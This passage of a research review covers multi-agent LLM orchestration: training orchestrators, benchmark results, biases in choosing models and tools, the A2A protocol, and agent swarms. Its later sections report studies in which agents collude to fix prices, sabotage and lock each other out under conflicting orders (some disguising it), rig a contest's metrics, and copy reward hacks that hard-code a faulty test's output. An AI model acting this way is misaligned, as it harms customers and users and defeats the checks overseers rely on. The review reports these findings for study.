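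The same problem applies to each message an orchestrator sends. In Zhang's collection of 84 works, only one method, C3, explicitly estimates how a different message would have changed the result. Eight works give feedback at the orchestrator level, compared with 23 at the level of individual agents.

### Learning when to stop

Zhang found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop, but some training affects it. AOrchestra's expert examples include the point where the expert chose "Finish", so the orchestrator learns to stop in similar situations. But it copies the expert's timing, which may have been too early or too late.

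E³-Orch comes closer to what Zhang was looking for. When its training program reruns a task from the end of a milestone, it can compare answering now with setting another milestone. But the program scores each option on the evidence that it leads to success, and that score doesn't measure whether another round would justify the resources it would use.

Moonshot does take computation into account when training a single model's reasoning, using a method the *Kimi K2.5* report calls Toggle. If the model already solves a problem often enough, a right answer earns its reward only when it stays within a length limit based on the lengths of the model's earlier right answers. The limit doesn't apply to harder problems. Training also alternates between periods with and without the limit, because models that always train under a strict limit tend not to reason at greater length when they later need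 to.

Toggle cut the text written by an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of accuracy. A similar rule could in principle limit the number of subagents on tasks that an orchestrator already solves. It would be harder to apply, because the orchestrator has to judge from summaries alone when other agents have done enough work.

### SwarmBench

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 samples from eight kinds of task. Three kinds mainly test how well the orchestrator divides the work: downloading batches of files, answering questions about long collections of documents, and solving hard mathematics problems. Three others test whether it creates suitable subagents: reviewing research papers from several perspectives, finding the cause of computer failures, and a treasure hunt in which subagents with two roles look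 for keys and open chests. The last two, writing long surveys and filling in tables from web searches, test how well it combines the results.

Every orchestrator used the same software and chose its subagents' models from the same pool of cheaper models. Orchestrators couldn't use tools or answer the task themselves, and they received only part of the task's information. These rules were meant to make the score depend more on orchestration than on the model's knowledge.

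| Model in charge | Average of all eight | Mathematics | Batch download | Treasure hunt | Web search tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 10.3 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 2.4 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 0.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 6.0 | 19.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 57.1 | 36.5 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
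| Claude Haiku 4.5, working alone | 23.8 | 31.6 | 40.1 | 0.5 | 7.0 |

GPT-5.4 led on six of the eight tasks, but it scored only about 10 on the treasure hunt and on finding the causes of failures, and no other orchestrator did better on either.

Haiku is the only model that Gao and colleagues tested both as an orchestrator and alone. It averaged about nine points higher when leading a team, but did worse on batch downloads and on finding the causes of failures. Stronger orchestrators such as GPT-5.4 weren't tested alone, so the results don't show how much GPT-5.4 gained from having subagents.

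The rules may not have fully separated orchestration from knowledge. Qwen3-30B had the lowest average score of the ten orchestrators but the third-highest in mathematics. Dividing a mathematics problem into steps takes some idea of how to solve it, so an orchestrator that is good at mathematics can probably put much of the solution into its instructions.

Kimi K2.5's result is more surprising because it was trained to run swarms, yet it came ninth of ten on average. It kept more subagents working at once than any other model, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Kimi may have learned to start subagents readily without learning to divide unfamiliar work well. It was also working with different software and with subagents from other companies, whereas in training it had directed earlier versions of itself. It came second on the treasure hunt and on finding the causes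 of failures, but each task had only about 50 samples, so a few lucky runs could account for that.

Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how well each orchestrator divided the work, delegated it and combined the results. The orchestrators consistently scored lowest on combining results. The researchers then added lessons from earlier runs, including descriptions of what each model in the pool does well, to the orchestrator's prompt. This improved performance on several tasks.

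### Claude Code and Codex

In Claude Code, the model starts subagents with a tool call. Each subagent gets its own context, a system prompt (standing instructions) and permission to use certain tools. Claude Code comes with some subagents, and users can define more. Ruan and colleagues point out that these are typically fixed specialists designed by people. With fixed specialists, the model decides when to use one and what to ask of it but, unlike AOrchestra, doesn't design a new one for the task.

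OpenAI presents its Codex app as a command centre for several coding agents that work in parallel. A person can therefore divide the work between agents or leave that to a model. Zhang notes that the public material on both products covers parallel work, starting new agents during a task and the software around the model.

Anthropic has also described an experiment in which 16 copies of Claude worked in parallel to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The experiment is evidence that Anthropic's models can share a large job, but it doesn't show whether they were specially trained to do so.

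According to Zhang, neither company had disclosed by May 2026 whether it uses reinforcement learning to train its models to coordinate other agents. Moonshot's account of K2.5 was the clearest public example of such training. GPT-5.4's lead on SwarmBench could come from general ability, training to coordinate other agents that OpenAI hasn't described, or both.

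## What distorts the choice of a tool or collaborator?

An orchestrator with a large pool of models can still send almost all of its work to one or two of them. GPT-5 did this in the ToolOrchestra tests when Su and colleagues let it call other models as well as its basic tools, and its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 35.1% to 21.2%.

### Favourite models

Su and colleagues counted how often each orchestrator called each model, averaged over three benchmarks. Only two of the five orchestrators, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, were also in the pool of models to call, and so could call another copy of themselves.

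| Model in charge | Calls to GPT-5 per task | Calls to GPT-5-mini | Calls to all other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Two habits may distort the choice. Some models favour themselves or closely related models. GPT-5 made 98% of its model calls to itself or GPT-5-mini, and Llama made more than half of its calls to another copy of itself. Some models also default to the strongest model regardless of cost, as Qwen3-8B and Claude Opus 4.1 did with GPT-5.

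It is hard to tell whether GPT-5 chose GPT-5-mini because the two models are related or because GPT-5-mini is cheap. The prompt asked for the best results at the lowest cost, and GPT-5 may partly have been following that instruction, since its average cost fell from 30 to 18 cents per question when it could call other models.

Claude Opus 4.1 is a clearer case, because Anthropic made it and OpenAI made GPT-5. It benefited from relying on GPT-5, as its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 19.8% with basic tools to 34.6% when it could also call other models, and its average cost fell from 76 to 53 cents. Orchestrator-8B scored 37.1% for 9 cents, so defaulting to the strongest model wasted money more than it reduced accuracy.

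GPT-5's drop may also have come from delegation itself. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared delegation with direct tool use, including on questions about events after the orchestrator's training data ended. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy. When the orchestrator lacked the necessary knowledge, delegating could make its answers much less accurate, while the same model did much better using tools directly. In the ToolOrchestra test, GPT-5 made 1.2 searches per task, compared with 2.5 for Orchestrator-8B, so it may have been querying other models for facts it should have looked up.

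Reinforcement learning turned Qwen3-8B into Orchestrator-8B and reduced its reliance on GPT-5. Before training, 71% of its model calls went to GPT-5. After training, 33% did, and its total model calls had fallen by about 40%. The training had little effect on calls to Qwen3-32B, which is from the same model family as Qwen3-8B. Those went from 1.4 to 1.3 per task.

Not all models favour others from the same company. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 11 models from seven companies delegate to one another, then compared calls within each company with what random choice would produce. For example, if two of the ten other models came from a model's own company, random choice would send them 20% of its calls. GPT-5.5 called OpenAI's other models 3.65 times as often as chance, though it made only 52 calls. Gemini 3 Flash called Google's other models about 1.5 times as often as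 chance, while Gemini 3.1 Pro called them less often than chance. Anthropic's models called one another about as often as chance.

One remedy is to hide the names, as Uno-Orchestra did during training. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also found that orchestrators gave extra work to their own family, and that hiding identities helped most consistently of three safeguards.

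Another is to show orchestrators how the other models have performed. Gao and colleagues measured each model's success at seven skills, such as finding information or doing calculations. They then checked how often an orchestrator delegated to the model with the best record on the skill it seemed to need. Choosing at random among ten models would pick that model 10% of the time.

| Information about the other models | Delegations to the best model |
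|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Companies' claims and public rankings, in the prompt | 7.5% |
| Summaries of past runs by two other models, in the prompt | 15.5% |
| Measured success rates, in the prompt | 20.8% |
| Measured success rates, only on request | 29.5% |

Measured records helped most when the orchestrator had to request them. Gao and colleagues suggest that a list in the prompt makes models more likely to react to familiar names instead of reading the records.

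However, better choices did not lead to better results. On the GAIA research tasks, the average score was 40.7% with names only and 40.8% with records on request. One reason is that agents rarely delegated, and the records made them delegate even less, from 0.41 times per task to 0.19. The effect also varied widely by model. Gemini 3 Flash improved by 16.5 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped by 4.5.

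### Wording, position and brand

Tools raise a similar problem, because the description is usually the only information a model has about a tool. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two tools that worked identically and edited the description of one. The table shows the ratio of a model's correct uses of the edited tool to its correct uses of the original.

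| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A claim to be the most effective tool, with advice to use it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| A claim that the tool is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Developed by Google" | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| A claim of over 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| An example of how to use it | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Several additions at once | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Preferring a tool that has a usage example is reasonable, because the example can help a model call the tool correctly. But a false claim that one of two identical tools was the most effective had by far the largest effect of any single addition. Reasoning before answering didn't prevent this in OpenAI's o4-mini, which correctly used the tool with that claim in 87.2% of cases and never correctly used the original.

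A tool's position also affected how often models used it. When both tools had the same description, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. Faghih and colleagues therefore tested every edited description in both positions.

None of this affected accuracy much in the experiment, because either tool could do the task. It would matter if the better-described tool were slower, more expensive or less reliable.

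Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, looked for similar preferences among real online services. They chose ten jobs, such as translation and weather forecasting, with five interchangeable services for each. Seven models each handled 100 requests per job, and each request ran five times so that every service came first once. The researchers measured how far the choices were from an even split:

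bias = ½ × sum over all services of |service's share of the calls − equal share|

With five services, an equal share is 20%. If one service gets 60% of the calls and the others get 10% each, the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the calls would have to move to make the split even.

The models' bias towards particular services ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Their bias towards particular positions in the list ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 and tended to be stronger when no service stood out. Five of the seven models had broadly similar favourites, so an unpopular service could lose business from several AI companies' models at once.

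Blankenstein and colleagues found that the best predictor of a service's popularity was how closely its description matched the meaning of the request. But the features they measured explained less than 40% of the variation in a linear model. Some preferences may come from training data. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on text full of references to one language-identification service, that service's share of the calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

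Wording can also affect whether a model uses a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4 called a tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of attempts at graph problems, depending on which of three descriptions it saw. Qwen2.5-72B's rate of tool use varied by 99 percentage points between differently worded versions of the same problem. Ending every version with the same sentence eliminated this variation and reduced Llama 8B's from 69 points to 9. But it barely reduced Phi-4's, and it increased Qwen3-8B's from 10 points to 21.

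Shuffling the list of tools gives each one an equal chance of being first, which is an easy way to even out the effect of position over many requests. The model still favours whichever tool is first, and shuffling doesn't correct a preference for a particular provider.

Blankenstein and colleagues tried a method that deals with both. A small model picks out the tools that can do the job, and a program chooses one of them at random. Of the tools the small model picked, 99.6% were suitable, and it picked 89% of all the suitable ones. GPT-4.1 mini's calls became much more evenly spread, although one weather service still got less than its share.

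Choosing at random makes sense only if the remaining tools are equally good. If one is cheaper or more reliable, a program could choose on that basis instead. Faghih and colleagues propose giving models trustworthy records of how each tool has performed in actual use, but did not test this. The DecisionBench results suggest that such records can improve choices but may still leave many poor ones.

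### The first offer

A description matters less if an agent can ask questions before it chooses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant with a certain dish, outdoor seating and live music. It could search, send messages, receive offers and pay.

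The customer's benefit depended on getting everything requested:

benefit = (value of the request, if the purchase meets all of it) − price paid

Bansal and colleagues set the value of a suitable purchase at twice the average price of the requested items. If a meal usually costs $11, its value is $22, so an agent that buys a suitable one for $10 earns its customer $12. If the agent buys a $10 meal at a restaurant without the live music the customer asked for, the customer loses $10.

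Every model tested favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

An agent that takes the first offer saves time, but it may pay more than it needs to unless all the offers are equally good. Suppose three suitable restaurants charge $9, $11 and $13, and their offers arrive in random order. An agent that takes the first pays $11 on average, while one that waits for all three and picks the cheapest pays $9. If agents took the first offer, businesses would have more reason to reply quickly than to lower their prices.

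The order of the search results had much less effect on the leading models. GPT-4.1 chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its place in the list. Qwen3-4B chose the third business on the list in 57% of the restaurant tests and 67% of the contractor tests. Position bias seems to depend on the setting as well as the model, because GPT-4.1 had strongly favoured the first of two identical tools in the other experiment.

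Longer lists of search results led to worse purchases. When the number of results rose from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers they then accepted too readily.

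The study didn't test a way to keep the order of offers from influencing an agent's choice. A marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together in random order. The Contract Net Protocol already had deadlines for bids in 1980. Waiting would slow each purchase, and an agent might still compare the offers badly.

Descriptions that made false claims about awards and popularity also attracted extra payments from GPT-4o and two small open models, but had little effect on GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. More capable models resisted false claims better, but they still tended to accept the first offer.

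### Whom to believe

An agent that works with the same sources repeatedly could learn which ones to trust. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this. One agent, the listener, makes 10 to 15 decisions about something it can't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on reports from four scouts, which follow a script. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody tells the listener that any of them might be unreliable.

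The listener can work out which scout is lying because the reports overlap. If one scout says a road is clear and two others say it is blocked, the first has probably lied. One disagreement could be a mistake, but a scout that others keep contradicting deserves less trust.

Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies. One trusts everyone and averages all the reports. The other drops the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it, which is the perfect detector in this test. A model's progress from the first strategy to the second is:

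share of the gap closed = (model's accuracy − accuracy of trusting everyone) ÷ (accuracy of perfect detection − accuracy of trusting everyone)

If trusting everyone gives 60% accuracy and perfect detection gives 90%, a model with 81% accuracy has closed 70% of the gap.

Newer models closed more of the gap. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. So at least one model could adjust its trust without being warned.

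A second experiment tests the opposite problem, in which agents should listen to someone who disagrees with the group. Four agents choose between two options. The facts they all know favour the wrong one, but individual agents also know things that should change the decision. Psychologists call this setup a hidden profile. For example, if the agents are choosing whom to hire, all four might know that one candidate has more experience, while only one knows that this candidate has lost a required licence. That agent has to mention the licence, and the others have to take it seriously.

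Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance, because the shared facts favored the wrong choice. Single agents that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the groups failed because they didn't share or use what their members knew. Adding more agents with the same shared facts would probably not have helped.

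Making agents more suspicious in general would help against the lying scout but worsen the second problem, and making them more trusting would do the reverse. Anthropic argues that people handle this with institutions such as reputation, courts and peer review, which agents mostly lack.

An agent could tell the two situations apart, because other scouts contradict the liar's reports, whereas nobody in the licence example has evidence against the claim. It could therefore distrust sources that others repeatedly contradict, and check surprising claims that nobody else has confirmed. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so improving at one doesn't have to make an agent worse at the other.

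Anthropic reports no remedy for either problem. When one agent can read everything, the simplest solution is to give it all the facts. Otherwise, a workflow could require each agent to list what it knows before any of them suggests an answer. That would help with facts that agents fail to mention, but not with facts that other agents ignore.

### Would a human-written rule do better?

A rule that always calls the same weather service isn't affected by a rival's description or by the order in which services are listed. But these may have influenced the person who wrote the rule, and other kinds of rule can build in the same distortions.

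| Distortion | A rule that would share it |
|---|---|
| Favouring one company's models | Use only models from our usual supplier |
| Defaulting to the strongest model | Send every difficult query to the most expensive model |
| Sensitivity to wording | Pick the tool whose description best matches the request |
| Favouring a position in the list | If two tools score equally, use the first |
| Taking the first offer | Accept the first offer that meets the requirements |
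| Believing a liar | Average all the reports |
| Ignoring a decisive fact | Go with the majority |

By default, agents using the Contract Net Protocol bid on the most recently announced type of task. This distorted the choice, but anyone who read the protocol could see the default and replace it.

An untrained orchestrator's tendencies are harder to find because no one has written them down. Su and colleagues found GPT-5's by running it on hundreds of problems and counting its calls, but they could not tell whether it called GPT-5-mini because the two models were related or because GPT-5-mini was cheap.

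## What happens when agents share work with nobody in charge?

When an orchestrator assigns all the work, its tendencies affect every part of a task. In groups without an orchestrator, each agent chooses what to work on and whom to ask for help, as the nodes in the Contract Net Protocol did. The agents need a way to find one another and pass on work, and the group's results also depend on how each agent reacts to what the others do.

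### Finding an unfamiliar agent

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for handing work to an agent that somebody else built and runs. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version came out in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol assumes the agent asking for help can see only the other agent's published description and the progress of the work, not its tools, memory, model or plans.

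That description is the agent card, a short file written by the agent's operator. It gives the agent's name, its skills with example requests, the ways to connect to it and any login it requires. Delegation then works like this:

1. The agent that wants help, called the client, gets the card. A public agent's card has a standard location on its operator's website, so the client only needs to know the site. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes two alternatives. A company can keep a registry that agents search by skill, or put the card's location directly into the client's settings.
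2. The client reads the skills and decides whether the agent suits the job. It connects using the first method on the card that it supports.
3. The client sends a message. The other agent either answers straight away or opens a task with its own ID and status.
4. The client follows the task by checking its status, keeping a connection open or asking for notifications. The task can pause while the other agent waits for information or authorisation.
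5. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Whatever it produced, such as a document, comes back as an artifact.

In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) give the example of a restaurant manager's agent that asks suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times for an urgent ingredient order. If the ingredient is unavailable, a supplier's agent can suggest a substitute and wait for an answer before continuing.

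Unlike the Contract Net Protocol, A2A has no call for proposals that goes out to every agent. The client has to decide which agents to contact, and no global directory lists them, so people often still choose the candidates. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes a process in which the user gives the orchestrator one or more addresses along with the task.

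An operator can sign an agent's card, which lets a client check who published it and whether anyone has changed it. But a signature doesn't show that the agent can do what the card claims. A client that chooses agents by reading their cards can therefore be misled by exaggerated descriptions, the same problem that distorts the choice of tools.

### How widely agents use the protocol

More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). That count comes from the foundation that hosted the project at the time, and an organisation can support a standard without using it much. In August the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that also looks after the Model Context Protocol, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic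 A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

Some large companies use A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei made A2A the standard way for Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, to pass work to agents inside apps. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support A2A on their cloud platforms.

Public use appears small. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a directory of online services, lists 421 providers that publish a card, of which 258 follow the current standard. Neither count includes agents that companies use only internally, and the domain search may have missed cards on subdomains.

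Rijo (2026) reports in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol. Dougherty (2026), a developer who favours A2A, writes in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that usage remains low and that the most advanced multi-agent work still happens on a single machine.

Eon, a cloud data company, used the A2A protocol to connect its assistant to three of its own specialist agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that the protocol didn't pass on the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer, though Eon would choose it again.

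For now, then, agents that work together are more likely to be run by one operator than to belong to different operators and find each other through their cards. Most of the experiments below also use agents run by one operator, usually copies of a single model.

### A swarm looking for software flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents ran on separate virtual machines, received the same prompt, and could post on a shared forum. Nobody assigned them parts of the code. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

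For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that worked independently, each on a part of the code chosen in advance. Both groups used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

| | Swarm with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The swarm found more than 12 times as many flaws as the independent agents but used about four times as many tokens, so it found roughly three times as many per token. Much of that remaining advantage arose because the swarm could search anywhere, while Anthropic had told the independent agents to focus on each project's core code. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core.

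Anthropic judged the two methods comparable when counting only flaws in the core code. Half of 266 flaws would still be about 4.9 per million tokens, but the independent agents found so few flaws that chance alone could have put their rate anywhere from about 2 to 5 per million.

The swarm could communicate and choose where to search, while the independent agents could do neither. A third group that could search anywhere but had no forum would show how much each difference contributed. Without that group, the experiment gives better evidence for letting agents choose where to search than for letting them communicate.

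The forum may still have helped. Agents in the swarm built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such coordination to outperform uncoordinated searching in future. The choice of model also made a large difference. A swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws.

Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The independent agents found nine that the swarm missed, even though the swarm had a much larger budget. Agents that choose their own targets may all skip the same dull code, whereas a fixed assignment makes sure that an agent reads it.

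### Assigned roles and a chief executive

Agents can easily split up a search for flaws, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Building a program as a group is harder because the parts have to work together. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a text-based, open-world fantasy game played in a web browser. Each group had a forum and a shared code repository.

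Anthropic tried three prompts. In one, it told the agents to form teams and work together. In another, it specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the last, it made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent.

The prompts made little difference. All the games were bad. They had baffling controls, were very hard to learn, and ran at speeds that didn't suit people.

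The models did differ in how they worked together. To change shared code, an agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that becomes part of the program once somebody merges it. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both left most unresolved, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running newer models merged most of theirs.

Anthropic also measured how much the agents worked on the same files:

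code sharing = sum over files of (share the agent wrote × share others wrote) ÷ sum over files of (share the agent wrote)

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 1 = 0.18, while one that wrote 10% of each of ten files would score 0.9.

On this measure, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared a lot of work and had a high merge rate. A high merge rate can therefore mean either that agents cooperate well or that they hardly cooperate.

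This is weak evidence that human ordering doesn't matter. Every game was bad, so the test can't show much about which way of organising the work is better. The order was also only an instruction in a prompt. In a fixed workflow, software makes sure that the testers run after the programmers, and Anthropic's description doesn't suggest that the groups had anything similar. People decided that there would be a chief executive, but the chief was another copy of the model, so a model still decided who did what.

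Anthropic concluded that models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction. Giving that direction is different from putting the steps in order. A person playing an early version would have noticed at once that it ran at the wrong speed, but the play testers in the prescribed teams were agents and may not have seen a problem. Anthropic didn't test groups with a human player.

### Identical choices

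A group can also fail because its members are too much alike. Copies of the same model with similar prompts tend to make the same choices, even when they have many options. Anthropic gives several examples:

- In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copy of the code exactly the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
- In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
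- When Anthropic asked a group to each make something impressive, more than half the agents built one of two things: a program that draws realistic light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have talked to one another about their plans, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Identical choices do no harm when they only duplicate a story title, but they matter more when agents share a limited resource. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. Asking more often is sensible for a single agent, but it stops working when every agent does it. One run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs, about 20,000 requests per job.

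Similarity also weakens the case for having several agents check the same work. Suppose each of five agents has a 10% chance of missing an error. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it in one case out of 100,000. If they always make the same mistakes, all five miss it in one case out of ten, and the four extra checks catch nothing that the first one missed.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. Using several companies' models should help, but perhaps less than hoped, since most of the models in the BiasBusters experiments had similar favourites.

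### Sellers that fix prices

Similar agents can also stop competing. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit.

Suppose four sellers each pay $10 per unit for a product that 100 customers want. If they all charge $15, each sells 25 units and makes a $125 profit. One seller could charge $14, win every customer and make $400, but the others would probably cut their prices in the next round. This competition pushes the price towards $10, where nobody makes much. If the game lasts many rounds, the sellers earn more by all keeping to $15, at the customers' expense.

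When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without direct messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because competing sellers can also end up at the same price. The sign to look for is a price that stays well above cost. Anthropic counts that as collusion too, and if that is right, a regulator would have to watch prices, because reading agents' messages wouldn't be enough to catch it.

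The agents were following their instructions when they agreed on prices, since doing so was a good way to make a profit. But customers rely on sellers to compete for the same sales, even though dividing those sales would be better for the sellers. An agent that coordinates well may therefore be useful in one setting and harmful in another.

### Incompatible orders

Agents with different principals can receive contradictory instructions. Anthropic told each of three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language. The program ran on a shared machine, and at first none of the agents knew about the others. No result could satisfy all three instructions. Anthropic tested each model this way 120 times, for up to four hours each time.

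Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents interfered with one another's work, and some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or nothing was settled.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, agents left notes in the shared files, apologised, removed their hostile code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to step in.

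The 98% figure describes only how runs ended. Along the way, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview sometimes ended the conflict by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. More capable models can also take drastic action faster, and Anthropic found that they didn't always cooperate better.

Agents can also reach a truce without doing what their users wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. One agent looked for measures that would appear neutral but favour its own language, Rust. The losing agents then stopped following their users' instructions. This was much better than sabotage, but three agents had settled a question that a person should probably have decided.

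Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, so the problem isn't purely artificial, but the set-up made conflict almost certain. The agents also had enough control over the shared machine to remove one another's access. Narrower permissions would have prevented the lockouts but left the contradictory instructions in place.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents that share their work can learn bad methods from it as well as good ones. One bad method is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how this spreads among agents, with the methods and predictions recorded in advance.

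Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test. Suppose the right answer for some input is 7 but the test expects 8, so correct code fails. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent could add a line that returns 8 for that one input, which the instructions forbade.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of earlier submissions. A program marked each code submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and "rejected" if it didn't.

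In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 44% of agents cheated even when working alone, compared with 6% of agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. So a badly worded rule about acceptance can be enough to lead an agent to cheat, even without a group.

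Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison alone doesn't prove that agents copied one another, because some problems may simply invite more cheating than others. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record, so that the number of cheats was the only difference:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
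|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing just one accepted cheat produced most of the effect. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites a 2026 study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Resistance to copying apparently depends on the model and the setting, not just the company.

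### Why agents copy a cheat

This may happen because agents take the "accepted" label to mean that cheating is allowed, or simply because the cheat shows them how to pass a test that no honest code can pass.

Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted than when it was marked as rejected or had no label. In their written reasoning, agents often said they copied the cheat because it had been accepted. Such reasoning can leave out the real cause of a model's behaviour, so the experiments with labels are better evidence that the label affects copying.

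The method matters too, because most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In another experiment, agents working alone saw a piece of cheating code with no sign of who wrote it, and the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. This effect was much smaller than an accepted cheat usually had in a team, so both explanations are probably partly right.

### A network of 256 agents

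Vaid also tested whether cheating could spread from one agent through a large group. In each of 12 networks, 256 agents worked for five rounds, and each could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, while 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. None of the work had labels.

On one of the two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% in the last round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Nobody had marked the cheat as accepted, so cheating can evidently spread without approval.

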